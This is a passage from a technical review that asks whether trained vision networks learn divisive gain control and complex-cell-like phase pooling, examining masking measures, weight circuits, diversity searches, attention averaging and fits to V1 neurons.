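The angle between feature vectors ignores their lengths, which amounts to dividing each vector by its length. A mask can therefore reduce the angle a test produces even in a purely linear encoder, which only takes weighted sums of pixels. If plain grey gives a feature vector of length 1 and a grating adds a vector at right angles to it, a test of length 0.1 turns the total by 5.7°. The same test turns it by only 2.7° when there is a mask of length 1 in the test's direction, and by 4.0° when that mask is at right angles to both the test and the background.

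For a small test t, a background of length b and a mask of length m in the test's direction, the turn in radians is approximately

turn = t · b / (b² + m²)

The mask raises the threshold by a factor of 1 + (m/b)², where b corresponds to σ in the normalisation equation. The encoder itself has no gain control.

As a control, Cai and colleagues skipped the encoder and compared the raw images, which scored 0.51 with the grating mask and 0.67 with noise. If human thresholds were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a tenfold range, a measure that simply grew with test contrast, with no masking, would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.51 does not mean half of human masking.

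Raw images should show little masking by this measure, because the grey background dominates them. A grating of contrast 0.5 has about 0.35 times the background's length, so it raises the threshold by 13%. With the grating mask, 26 of the 43 trained encoders in the table of scores did worse than the raw images. DINOv2 did far better than the raw images, so the angle applied to raw pixels doesn't explain its result.

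A linear encoder could also do better if its filters responded weakly to uniform grey. If the background feature were a tenth as long, the same mask would raise the threshold by a factor of 13.5. Training might therefore produce human-like masking just by learning filters for edges and textures, with the division coming from the angle. The dip could help here because it would require something nonlinear, although an accelerating response curve would be enough. In a linear encoder with b at 0.2 and an unmasked threshold of 0.046, the threshold rises steadily to 0.065 with a mask of 0.1 and to 0.42 with a mask of 0.4.

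The raw images did even better on constancy. A grating of a given contrast turns the raw-image vector by the same angle whatever the width of its stripes, so equal contrasts always match. The error against human matches was 0.266, and only one trained encoder, a large DINOv2, had a smaller one (0.260). Raw pixels already have constancy by this measure, and most of the encoders lose some of it.

Training affects masking. Two OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 encoders trained on different collections of images scored 0.40 and 0.88 with the grating mask. The architecture and measure were the same, so the difference must come from the weights. But either a weaker background feature or real gain control could explain it.

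### Separating the measure, the architecture and the training

Many of these encoders contain layer normalisation, which gives the tokens nearly equal lengths. Ordinary distance between vectors of equal length depends only on the angle, so switching to ordinary distance after a final normalisation layer wouldn't remove the division. The distance has to be measured on features that the network has not yet normalised. However, a network can score high without layer normalisation. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO scored 0.89 with the noise mask, though only 0.37 with the grating.

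An untrained copy of each encoder would show how much masking comes from the architecture and the measure together. A bank of fixed edge filters, scored by the same angle measure, would show how much masking linear filtering can produce. In a transformer, one could also freeze the normalisation layers and attention weights at their values for plain grey while showing the masks. Any masking that remained when measured by ordinary distance could not come from the built-in divisions. Repeating this with a mask at right angles to the test pattern, on units that the mask doesn't excite, would help to distinguish pooling across units from a response curve that acts on each unit alone.

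Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, took one of these steps, although they aimed to predict how different two images look to people. They used the tokens of DINOv2-S after the first of its 12 blocks. They kept only the 64 directions in the 384-dimensional token space that most affect the network's final output, and measured ordinary distance along those directions.

One experiment mapped the network's sensitivity across a photograph by adding faint gratings to each of 234 small cells and measuring how far the tokens moved. The tokens moved less where local contrast was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.86. The network was 2.3 times as sensitive in the smoothest quarter of the photograph as in the most textured quarter. In another test on 16 images, the median correlation was −0.89.

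A linear encoder measured by ordinary distance would be equally sensitive at every contrast, so the fall in gain is real. The step that turns pixels into tokens is linear, so the change must arise inside the first block. That block contains layer normalisation, attention and a GELU curve, and the division in layer normalisation is an obvious candidate for the cause.

The masking also depended on orientation. Gratings aligned with the edges already in a cell generally moved the tokens less than gratings that crossed those edges. This resembles human masking, but layer normalisation can produce it without any learned pool, because it shrinks a change along the token's existing direction more than a change at right angles to it, as in the linear encoder, where the turn was 2.7° in the first case and 4.0° in the second. Tests on an untrained DINOv2-S and a run with frozen divisors would show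 whether training adds to the effect.

Saini and colleagues also give a reason to take the linear explanation of the angle results seriously. When they chose the 64 most influential directions directly after the linear step, uniform colour accounted for only 0.28% of the energy of the corresponding filters. The position vectors and biases still add a constant to each token, so the background feature doesn't disappear.

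### Asking a language model what it sees

A multimodal language model accepts images and produces text, so researchers can ask it directly whether a pattern is visible. In *Contrast sensitivity in multimodal large language models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2026) used such questions to measure contrast sensitivity without choosing a distance measure for feature vectors. They tested eight small open models, including versions of Qwen2.5VL, InternVL and LLaVA, none newer than 2025.

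The images contained noise filtered to a narrow band of spatial frequencies, at 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 25 wordings to ask each model about a pattern, and took the contrast at which half of a model's answers were yes as its threshold. No model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. Qwen2.5VL-3B matched the shape best, with a correlation of 0.86, but its overall error was among the largest. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the smallest error but a correlation of only 0.54.

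These figures come from curves averaged over all the wordings, and averaging hides how poorly the curves for individual wordings can match the human one. In an earlier version of the study, *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models* (2025), the averaged curve for Qwen2.5VL-3B had a correlation of 0.85 with the human curve, but the mean correlation for individual wordings was −0.24.

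A yes-or-no question also mixes sensitivity with a tendency to answer yes. A model that always answers yes would seem extremely sensitive, and the fitted curve makes this worse because it sets the rate of yes answers at zero contrast to zero. Showing two images and asking which one contains the pattern would avoid much of the problem.

The measured curves seem to reflect which spatial frequencies the models rely on. In two InternVL3 models, classification accuracy fell most when researchers removed or disturbed the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) found a similar mismatch with people for colour. It tested more than 50 encoders and found only weak agreement with human colour discrimination.

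But thresholds on a plain background are weak evidence about gain control. At a contrast of 0.02, the grating in the worked example increases the divisor by only 1%, so the unit behaves almost as if it had no pool. Linear filters with different strengths could reproduce the entire human sensitivity curve, and a network with perfect divisive normalisation could fail to match it because its filters had the wrong strengths.

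### The missing curves for single units

Contrast-response curves for single units would be more informative than any of these measures, but published ones seem to be rare for networks trained only on images. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018) came fairly close to measuring them in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* They gave eight ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-V3, the same photographs at 11 contrasts. They recorded which channel was most active at each position in the first five convolutional layers.

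In Inception-V3, the channel with the strongest response stayed the same across contrasts at 61% of positions in the third layer, compared with 82% to 98% in the other four layers. The third layer is the last before the first max pooling. The two standard VGG networks also had their lowest percentage in the corresponding layer, and Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner proposed that this layer compensates for changes in contrast so that later layers don't need to.

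However, the identity of the most active channel can't be used to test for divisive normalisation, because dividing every channel at a position by the same number doesn't change which one is most active. Lowering the contrast of the input to a positively homogeneous network doesn't change it either. Changes in VGG's most active channel are therefore more likely to reflect biases, or a grey level that isn't zero at the input, than a shared divisor.

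Curves for individual units do exist for networks that learn from the brain. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) measured them in networks trained to predict activity in mouse V1 and fitted each one with

R = R₀ + Rₘₐₓ · cⁿ / (cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ)

Here R₀ is the baseline response, Rₘₐₓ is the response gain and C₅₀ is the contrast that gives half of that gain. For a single grating, this is the normalisation equation plus a baseline. The study accepted fits that explained as little as 10% of the variation in a curve, so an accepted fit is weak evidence of saturation and even weaker evidence of a pool. These networks also learn from neurons that may saturate, so they are poor evidence of what image training produces.

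Some tests use the output of a complete image-comparison program instead. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) raised the contrast of a striped patch on backgrounds of different contrast. The human response to such a patch rises quickly at low contrast and then levels off. The response of one program, PIM, was almost linear. The response of another, DISTS, rose extremely sharply at a background contrast of 0.3 but behaved quite differently at others.

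In *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision*, Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues (2025) list ten properties of early vision that a network should reproduce, including contrast saturation and masking by patterns of different frequency and orientation. They tested three models with built-in divisive normalisation. Among these, a segmentation network agreed less well with people than a model with hand-set filters. Divisive normalisation alone evidently doesn't guarantee human-like masking, which also depends on the filters and the normalisation pool.

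### When an autoencoder learns to divide

Variational autoencoders provide better evidence of learned division. The encoder in such a network reduces an image to a set of values called latents, with an estimate of how uncertain each one is, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latents that stray from an assumed distribution. In *Divisive normalization underlying efficient inference in a deep generative model account of V1*, Martos and colleagues (2025) asked when an autoencoder used as a model of V1 and trained on natural images develops divisive normalisation.

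A standard autoencoder gave limited evidence of it. They then made one latent, s, multiply everything that the decoder produces:

reconstructed image = s · f(z)

where z stands for the other latents and f for the rest of the decoder. With this change, the encoder showed several signatures of divisive normalisation.

Multiplying the decoder's output by s favors an encoder that divides. Suppose the encoder receives the same picture at contrasts of 0.2 and 0.8. Without s, a linear decoder's output can grow fourfold only if the latents do, whereas with s the latents can stay the same while s grows fourfold. To keep the latents the same, the encoder has to divide its filter outputs by an estimate of the overall scale, and a good estimate requires many filters.

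Such a scale is useful for natural images because when one filter responds strongly to part of a photograph, the outputs of others tend to vary more widely too. *Density Modeling of Images using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (2015) describes earlier work that treats local filter outputs as a random pattern multiplied by a shared positive number. In one version of that model, the best estimate of the pattern comes from a form of divisive normalisation.

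In *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) plotted the latents' responses to each image against the responses that linear filters would give, and used the slope as a normalisation index. The slope fell as contrast rose in the autoencoder with the scaling latent, but not in the standard autoencoder. They also fitted a model of divisive normalisation to both encoders and found larger pool weights in the one with the scaling latent.

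A falling slope isn't enough to show a shared divisor, because a fixed curve that flattens large responses could also produce it. The larger pool weights make a shared divisor more likely, but the evidence would be much stronger with a comparison to an equally flexible subtractive model and a test with masks. Nobody has yet identified the units that do the dividing.

*Brain-like Variational Inference* describes an autoencoder in which a multiplicative form of divisive normalisation follows from the equations for updating the latents. After training on still photographs, its units responded sooner to high-contrast gratings, as V1 neurons do. The division in this model comes from its design, whereas in the autoencoder with a scaling latent, the designers put a multiplication in the decoder and training produced the signatures of division in the encoder.

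An ordinary image classifier has no decoder that rewards it for separating contrast from content. It can also tolerate changes in contrast without gain control, as the bias-free ResNet-50 did.

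## Do trained networks contain units that pool like complex cells?

The evidence on pooling is better in one respect than the evidence on gain control, because researchers have traced the weights that feed some units resembling complex cells. The phase invariance those weights produce has to be calculated, because sums of a few rectified filters can differ widely in how phase-invariant they are.

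### Adding up rectified filters

Suppose a filter gives cos φ for a grating at phase φ. After a ReLU, it responds at only half of all phases. Adding its sign-reversed copy, also rectified, gives |cos φ|, which still falls to zero at 90° and 270°. Adding a second pair of filters a quarter of a cycle away gives |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which never drops below about 71% of its maximum.

| Inputs, all after a ReLU | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | Lowest response as a share of the highest | Physiologists' index |
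|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.57 |
| Filter plus reversed copy | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0% | 0 |
| Sum of two such pairs | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 71% | 0 |
| Maximum of two such pairs | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 71% | 0 |
| Sum of three filters, 120° apart | 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 87% | 0 |

Physiologists classify a cell as complex if it scores below 1 on their index, which measures how much the response varies at the grating's own frequency. A single pair's response rises and falls twice per cycle, so it scores a perfect 0 even though the pair doesn't respond at all at two phases. For networks, a safer measure is the lowest response across phases divided by the highest.

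Sign-reversed copies are also unnecessary. Three filters a third of a cycle apart do better than two sign-reversed pairs, so searching the weights only for reversed copies would miss some good candidates.

### Complex Gabor units in InceptionV1

Most filters in the first convolutional layer of InceptionV1 either detect colour contrast or are Gabor filters, which resemble small striped patches. The Gabor filters nearly always come in sign-reversed pairs. In the next convolutional layer, conv2d1, a family of units called complex Gabors receives positive weights from several filters of similar orientation, including both members of such pairs. These units still respond best to a particular orientation, but their response depends much less on an edge's exact position or on which side of it is dark.

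The wiring is unusually easy to read because conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution, with a single weight between each pair of channels. Its weights therefore can't combine one filter's outputs from neighbouring positions. Any tolerance to position has to come from combining filters with different phases at the same position, or from earlier processing.

InceptionV1 has a maximum pooling layer between these two convolutions. The first layer's outputs lie 2 pixels apart, which is a quarter of a cycle for stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, and the pooling layer takes the largest of three neighbours in each direction. One filter's pooled output still falls to zero at one phase. But if a conv2d1 unit adds the pooled outputs of a filter and its reversed copy, the sum never falls below 50% of its maximum, whereas without the pooling layer it would fall to zero. So a unit can look fairly phase-invariant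 with only half the necessary filters, because the pooling layer that the designers built in compensates for the missing ones.

The selection of inputs is learned, since nothing in the architecture makes a unit give positive weights to both members of a pair, or to filters of one orientation and not others. To measure how much this selection achieves alone, one could replace the maximum with the middle of the three values, keep the weights, and record the phase curve again. One could also remove the weights from the reversed copies. A unit with two full pairs would then compute ReLU(cos φ) + ReLU(sin φ), which is zero for a quarter of the cycle. Without interventions like these, the weights are good evidence of a pooling stage but not conclusive.

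"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" describes its unit families as ad hoc and says that many units received only a few minutes' attention. Its label "complex Gabor" is therefore a starting point for measurement.

### Units that ignore rotation

Similar wiring appears for larger patterns. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes sets of InceptionV1 units that detect different versions of the same feature, such as curve detectors in ten rotated copies. Later units often combine a whole set, which makes them invariant to rotation. Colour-contrast units at several orientations feed units that detect one colour surrounded by another, and curve detectors feed circle detectors. In each case, the spatial pattern of the weights rotates with the feature.

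A unit can combine several detectors and be unaffected by rotation without pooling. Suppose a circle detector takes input from eight curve detectors placed around the circle, with weights of 1 and a bias of −5. A full circle gives 8 − 5 = 3, and a single curve gives zero. Rotating the circle doesn't change the response, but only because a rotated circle looks the same. The unit needs at least six of the eight curves at once, while a pooling unit responds to any one of several alternatives.

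Two of the other circuits look more like pooling. A detector for horizontal lines receives excitation from horizontal colour contrasts of every hue and inhibition from vertical ones, so it is selective for orientation but not hue. A dog-head detector combines units for heads facing left and right. Showing the network one hue or one head direction at a time would test whether each is enough to activate the detector. The weights alone aren't enough to determine this, because the response also depends on the bias and the other inputs.

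Olah and colleagues chose some of their examples because the weights were clean, and they warn that a family can have gaps or a member with slightly different wiring. They also trained a network designed so that half its units came in 16 rotated copies and the other half ignored rotation. They found many of the same families in it, including curve and boundary detectors. This supports the idea that the families are real, but it can't show that networks learn to pool them, because the design made those units ignore rotation.

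### Searching for different images with the same effect

Weights are hard to read beyond the first few layers, and the usual search for a unit's favourite image doesn't help. A complex cell with slightly uneven inputs has one best phase, so the search returns a single grating, just as it would for a simple cell. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, instead searched for a batch of images that all excite a unit but differ from one another as much as possible. They maximised

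L = Σᵢ yᵢ + α · Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the unit's response to image xᵢ, and P is the image's probability under a model of natural images, included to discourage unnatural noise. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured in the activity of the preceding convolutional layer. The weight λ sets how much diversity counts. All the images have the same overall strength, so the search can't raise the response just by raising contrast.

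Using the smallest distance instead of the average rewards sets of gratings that cover the whole cycle. Six gratings are 108° apart on average whether they are evenly spaced or split equally between two opposite phases, but their smallest separation is 60° when evenly spaced and 0° when split.

Cadena and colleagues first tried the method on a model complex cell that summed several rectified filters and whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase. Without the diversity term, four of six searches ended at the same image. With a suitable λ, the six images spread evenly over all phases. A larger λ produced images that no longer excited the cell properly, so for each unit they used the largest λ that kept the average response above a threshold, which was 90% of the maximum for trained networks.

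VGG-19 is a deeper relative of VGG16, trained on ImageNet. In its 256-channel layer conv3_1, diversity rose by a factor of 2 to 100 while responses stayed above 90%. The increase was much smaller for units in a network with the same design but random weights, which is good evidence that training produced the invariance.

The factor is a poor measure of how invariant a unit is. It is the ratio of the smallest distance between images found with the diversity term to the smallest distance found without it, and without the term several searches may end at nearly the same image. Suppose two units are equally phase-invariant, and the closest two gratings found with the term are 60° apart in phase for both. If the closest two found without it happened to be 30° apart for one unit and 1° apart for the other, the factors would be about 2 and 60.

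VGG-19 also has two max pooling layers before conv3_1. The random network has them too, so they can't produce the difference alone, but they could add to the effect of the trained filters. No pooling layer comes before conv1_2, and its units were also more invariant than those of the random network. The weights and ReLUs must account for this invariance, though it may be of a simple kind because each unit receives input from only 5×5 pixels.

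### Textures and shapes

The invariance came in two main forms. Some units detected textures. One, for example, responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position or orientation of the lines. Other units detected a shape at a fixed position despite local changes in it, for example a circular pattern whose contours could vary in size and colour.

To measure the first form, Cadena and colleagues generated an image twice as wide as the receptive field and adjusted it so that every crop excited the unit. The shift index is the average response to the crops divided by the average response to the six diverse images. It is higher for a phase-invariant unit, which responds wherever the crop falls, than for a unit that responds only when a feature is in one place.

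For the second form, they averaged the diverse images in pairs, restored the usual strength, and measured how much of the response survived. A complex cell should do well here too, because averaging two gratings of different phase gives a grating with a phase in between. (It wouldn't do perfectly. With six evenly spaced phases, 3 of the 15 pairs are opposites that cancel, so an ideal complex cell would score about 0.8.)

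Across many layers of VGG-19, units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other. Complex cells should score high on both, so most of the texture units are probably something else. For example, the unit for dark grids responds to them at any orientation, whereas a complex cell responds best to a particular orientation. VGG-19 clearly learned phase invariance, but counting its phase-invariant units would overstate how many complex cells it contains.

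The shape units may depend on complex-cell-like pooling in a way the shift test misses. Cadena and colleagues give the example of a corner detector built from two complex cells, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge. The detector still responds if the horizontal edge moves slightly up or down, or the vertical edge slightly left or right. Both inputs pool over phase, but the detector fails the shift test because moving the entire corner takes it out of place.

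### The missing units in ResNet-50

Cadena and colleagues repeated the analysis on the early blocks of ResNet-50, choosing layers with receptive fields of similar size. The diverse images varied less on average than those for the first network, and almost no units were phase-invariant, but tolerance to local deformation was strong. Both networks were trained on ImageNet and classified its images about equally well.

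This is in tension with universality, the idea that different networks trained on natural images learn much the same features. Olah and colleagues report finding at least some sets of transformed features in every such model they studied. But a network can have rotated or shifted copies of a feature without having units that pool them, and this may be true of ResNet-50. At a minimum, a network can classify photographs well without single units that have the phase invariance found in VGG-19.

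The result doesn't show that ResNet-50 lacks pooling. Each of its blocks contains three convolutions, so phase-invariant units could sit inside a block without appearing at its output. The skip connections may also spread a phase-invariant signal over several channels that each look phase-dependent. If the deformation-tolerant units work like the corner detector, they are weak evidence of this. A fairer test would search for directions in activation space instead of single channels, and score each direction by its lowest response over all phases.

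It's also unclear which part of the design matters. ResNet-50 has skip connections and batch normalisation, which VGG-19 lacks, and larger filters in its first layer. Training several VGG-like networks, each with just one of these changes, would help identify which matters.

### Hard-wired invariance as a yardstick

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, measured invariance with a threshold, so that a unit with a constant output would not score well. They set it separately for each unit so that about 1% of random inputs made the unit "fire". The score is

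S = L / G

where G is the share of random inputs that make the unit fire, and L is the share that do so among shifted or rotated versions of its best inputs. If 60% of the shifted versions still work, the score is 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. The highest possible score is about 100.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied their invariance measure to a convolutional deep belief network, an early design trained without labels, in which each layer ended with a form of maximum pooling. When gratings changed phase, the score was 68.7 in the first layer and 95.3 in the second, close to the measure's limit. For natural videos with sideways movement, the scores were 15.2 and 23.0. Because the network had pooling by design, they took these results mainly as a sign that the measure works.

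Their other networks, stacked autoencoders, had no pooling layers and learned to reconstruct patches of photographs. Depth increased their average invariance only slightly, and the deeper ones were a little less tolerant to shifts but more tolerant to rotation. The scores of the two designs aren't directly comparable because their receptive fields differ in size. Still, the autoencoders show that stacking layers and training on photographs need not produce much pooling. Reconstruction may be the wrong task for learning to pool, because it requires the network to preserve the position of every edge.

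### What training does to pooling layers

Classification gives a network more reason to ignore small movements. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, trained modified VGG networks that differed only in how they shrank their maps. They then warped photographs slightly, moving points by up to 10 pixels on ImageNet images, and measured

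sensitivity = d(original, warped) / median d(original, another photograph)

where d is the distance between two patterns of activity in a layer, based on the angle between them. A value of 0 means that warping changed nothing, and 1 means that it changed the activity as much as switching to another photograph typically would.

Before training, networks with maximum pooling were less sensitive than networks with strided convolutions. Training on ImageNet made the pooling networks more sensitive, and the two kinds ended up with nearly the same sensitivity at every layer. This suggests that pooling had initially supplied more tolerance than the task needed. On CIFAR-10, networks that used five different ways of shrinking the maps also ended up with similar sensitivity. One of these methods kept only the top left value of every 2×2 block. That can't pool anything, so the convolutions around it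 must have learned the tolerance.

When the networks were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with random labels, their final sensitivity instead depended heavily on the type of layer. Natural images are therefore not enough to make the designs converge. The labels also have to reward a network for treating slightly different views as the same thing.

Ruderman and colleagues attribute the learned tolerance largely to smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar. A smooth filter has the same effect as an averaging step followed by a coarser filter. For example, applying the filter (1, 1, −1, −1) gives the same result as adding neighbouring pairs and then applying (1, 0, −1). They measured smoothness by dividing the summed differences between neighbouring weights by the total size of the weights, so lower values mean smoother filters. The filter (1, 1, −1, −1) scores 0.5, and (1,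 0, −1) scores 1.

Several results support the explanation. Random networks with artificially smoothed filters were less sensitive to warping. In artificial tasks where each class consisted of warped copies of one handwritten digit, stronger warping led to smoother filters. Filters also became smoother during training on photographs, with or without pooling layers.

In the networks with maximum pooling, however, the filters became smoother while the sensitivity rose. Smoothing alone should have lowered the sensitivity, so something else in those networks must have raised it. The changes in how channels combine are an obvious candidate, since the smoothness measure covers only weights for neighbouring positions.

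### When smoothing counts as pooling

Smooth filters don't always pool as a complex cell does. For example, a striped pattern might give a filter outputs of 1, 0, −1 and 0 at four positions a quarter of a cycle apart. Their average is zero and stays at zero as the stripes move, so averaging blurs the stripes away, as equal weights on raw pixels would. If a ReLU comes first, the outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. As the stripes move, this average varies between 0.25 and 0.35, so its minimum is 71% of its maximum, the same as for the two pairs of filters. Equal weights across one rectified map can therefore give a unit phase invariance without any sign-reversed copies.

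Recent convolutional networks raise the same problem. In ConvNeXt V2, each 7×7 filter acts on a single channel, and no other filter in a block combines neighbouring positions. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, analysed eight filters that can replace the thousands the network learns. Six measure differences between neighbouring positions, one sharpens, and one takes a weighted average over a round area with a spread of at most about 1.5 positions. Replacing all the learned filters with idealised versions of these eight reduced accuracy only slightly.

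*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* reports over 80% accuracy on ImageNet for networks whose filters stay fixed at the eight patterns throughout training. An earlier study, *Unveiling the Unseen*, sorted millions of trained filters from various models into a few clusters, each resembling a difference of two blobs. The case for universality therefore looks much stronger for filters than for phase-invariant units.

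The blob is the nearest thing in these networks to a learned average-pooling layer. But ConvNeXt's filters act on a running total of earlier blocks' outputs, which can be negative, so a blob may blur a striped signal away instead of pooling it. One can test this by drifting gratings past the channels that blobs act on, using each channel's preferred orientation. If a channel stays positive throughout, the blob extends existing phase invariance. If it swings between positive and negative, the blob removes fine detail.

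### Attention heads that average

A vision transformer can pool by spreading attention over several patches, and some of this pooling results from the architecture itself. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that softmax attention always acts as a low-pass filter, which preserves what the tokens have in common and weakens their differences. The attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so every output is a weighted average. Researchers mostly treat this filtering as a defect. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) describes how it makes tokens too similar in deep layers.

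Training determines how strongly a head averages, and the theorem also covers heads that average too weakly to pool. If two tokens have values of 1 and 0, and each puts a weight of 0.73 on itself and 0.27 on the other, the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.46, so the head pools. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, the difference shrinks only to 0.96, and the head nearly copies its input.

In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) measured how far away each attention head attends on average, as a fraction of the image's diagonal, and how evenly it spreads its attention, from 0 for a single patch to 1 for all patches equally. They trained small transformers on an 8×8 grid of patches. On CIFAR-100, the most local head had an average distance of 0.316 with the simplest training and 0.008 with a modern recipe.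 The drop depended on CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The distance was 0.024 or less in every version with CutMix and above 0.210 in every version without it.

These distances are too small for learned local pooling. On this grid, 0.008 is about 0.08 of a patch's width. Since the nearest neighbour is a full width away, at most 8% of the attention between patches goes to a different patch. A head that averaged evenly over a 3×3 block would have a distance of about 0.11 and a spread of about 0.53. The most local heads produced by CutMix are thus closer to copying than to pooling. Other heads in the same networks may well come closer to the 3×3 values, and those would be the ones to test.

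Transformers can also become insensitive to position without averaging over neighbours. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to recognise three-dimensional shapes given as lists of points. Their explanation for the networks' insensitivity to translation involves relative coordinates, which stay the same when all the points move together. For example, subtracting the first point from both gives 0 and 3 for points at 2 and 5, and still gives 0 and 3 after both move by 10 to 12 and 15. The trained networks also tolerated larger shifts than those in their training data. An image doesn't give a network a list of coordinates like this, so the mechanism may not carry over, but it shows why invariance in the output is weak evidence of pooling inside.

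Pooling at the end of a vision transformer can also be either built in or learned. Some designs average all the patches, while others classify from an extra class token that gathers information through attention. According to *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025), the average is inherently invariant to shifts, whereas the class token can only become invariant through training. Comparing the two designs before and after training would separate the effects of architecture and training fairly cleanly.

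### Phase in current vision transformers

Researchers have shown current transformers the stimuli needed to test whether single units pool like complex cells, but the published analysis discards the information that would answer the question. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed gratings at 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four phases to models including DINOv2, DINOv3, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. They found many orientation-selective units, especially in the early and middle layers, with tuning about as sharp as in V1. In one OpenCLIP model that they followed through training, these layers had more selective units than in the untrained network.

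Before measuring the tuning, however, they combined each unit's responses to the four phases by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A unit that responds with 1, 0, −1 and 0 gets a value of 0.71, and so does a unit that responds with 0.71 at every phase. Their tuning curves are therefore identical, even though the first unit is maximally phase-dependent and the second is perfectly phase-invariant. They had also already averaged the responses over patches, which can hide the difference too because the stripes fall differently on each patch.

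*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that change a network's internal activity as much as possible while a chosen unit keeps responding. The method is similar to that of Cadena and colleagues, and it works on a vision transformer. But in the transformer it examined the readout units, which give the final class scores. Those units should tolerate many changes whether or not any early unit pools over phase, so their tolerance is not evidence that early units pool like complex cells.

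The gratings used by Mohan and colleagues would be enough for a first test in the early layers. The test would keep the four phases and the patches separate, compare each unit's lowest response with its highest, and repeat the measurement with random weights. Eight phases would reveal variation that four can miss. For example, the sum of two pairs gives 1 at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° but reaches 1.41 in between, so it would look perfectly invariant if tested at only those four phases.

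## What do fits to neurons and added normalisation layers reveal?

The tests described so far examine a trained network directly, but researchers have also studied division indirectly. Some fit models with and without a divisive step to recordings from visual cortex and compare how well each model predicts the neurons' responses. Others add a divisive layer to an artificial network and train it again. If the network had already learned adequate gain control, the extra layer should change little.

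### Predicting V1 neurons

Burg and colleagues used recordings from 166 V1 neurons in two monkeys, which saw thousands of natural images and textures for 60 milliseconds each. They scored each model by the share of explainable variance it predicted, which is the variation in spike counts that comes from the images rather than from random differences between repeats. A perfect model would score 100%.

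| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| One linear filter and an output curve per neuron | 16.3% |
| Sums of rectified filters, no division | 46.6% |
| Sums of rectified filters, divided by an equally weighted pool | 48.9% |
| Sums of rectified filters, divided by a pool with learned weights | 49.6% |
| Convolutional network with three layers | 52.3% |

Letting each neuron add up several rectified filters, as a complex cell does, gave the largest improvement, 30 points. Learned division added another 3.0 points, but dividing by an equally weighted pool was enough to gain 2.3 of them. The weights that combined the divided features into a neuron's response could not be negative, so suppression between features had to come from the divisor.

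The three-layer network scored 2.7 points higher than the best divisive model, and Burg and colleagues leave open what it captures that the divisive model misses. Even the three-layer network failed to predict nearly half of the explainable variance. The comparison also gives no information about surround suppression, because the images were barely larger than the receptive fields. Predictions got worse when the researchers let the pool extend further across the image.

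### Broad or selective inhibition?

In the learned pool, features within 45° of a given feature's orientation contributed on average 1.5 times as much to its divisor as the other features did. With finer bins, the most similar orientations contributed 2.3 times as much as those at right angles. Some of this preference arose because the filters did not cover all orientations evenly, but equal weights gave a ratio of only 1.1, compared with 1.5 for the learned weights.

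In the first worked example, a mask at right angles reduced the response from 0.50 to 0.17. As a rough illustration, if the mask contributed 2.3 times less to the divisor, the response would be 0.27, which is still clear cross-orientation suppression. So one can't tell from the presence of suppression alone whether the pool is broad or selective.

Earlier experiments with gratings had mostly found broad suppression. Burg and colleagues review one study of cats in which suppression depended little on the mask's orientation in most cells, although masks close to the preferred orientation suppressed 3 of 14 cells more strongly. The use of natural images or the change of species might explain the difference. Anatomical studies of mice are partly consistent with both broad and tuned suppression. Parvalbumin cells connect to most nearby pyramidal cells regardless of tuning, but they inhibit those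 that share their visual preferences most strongly.

A selective pool would make gain control harder to find in a trained network. Each family of similar units might have its own divisor, rather than one signal suppressing the whole layer. A search for units with equal negative weights to every target would miss these divisors, so it should also look for equal negative weights within each family.

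*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) questions broad inhibition in a different way. The researchers trained networks to imitate individual neurons in monkey V1 and V4, and kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 models that predicted their neurons well enough. They ran 1.2 million photographs through these "digital twins". Many neurons fired steadily while the monkey looked at a grey screen. One kind of feature raised their firing above this baseline, and a different, equally specific kind lowered it.

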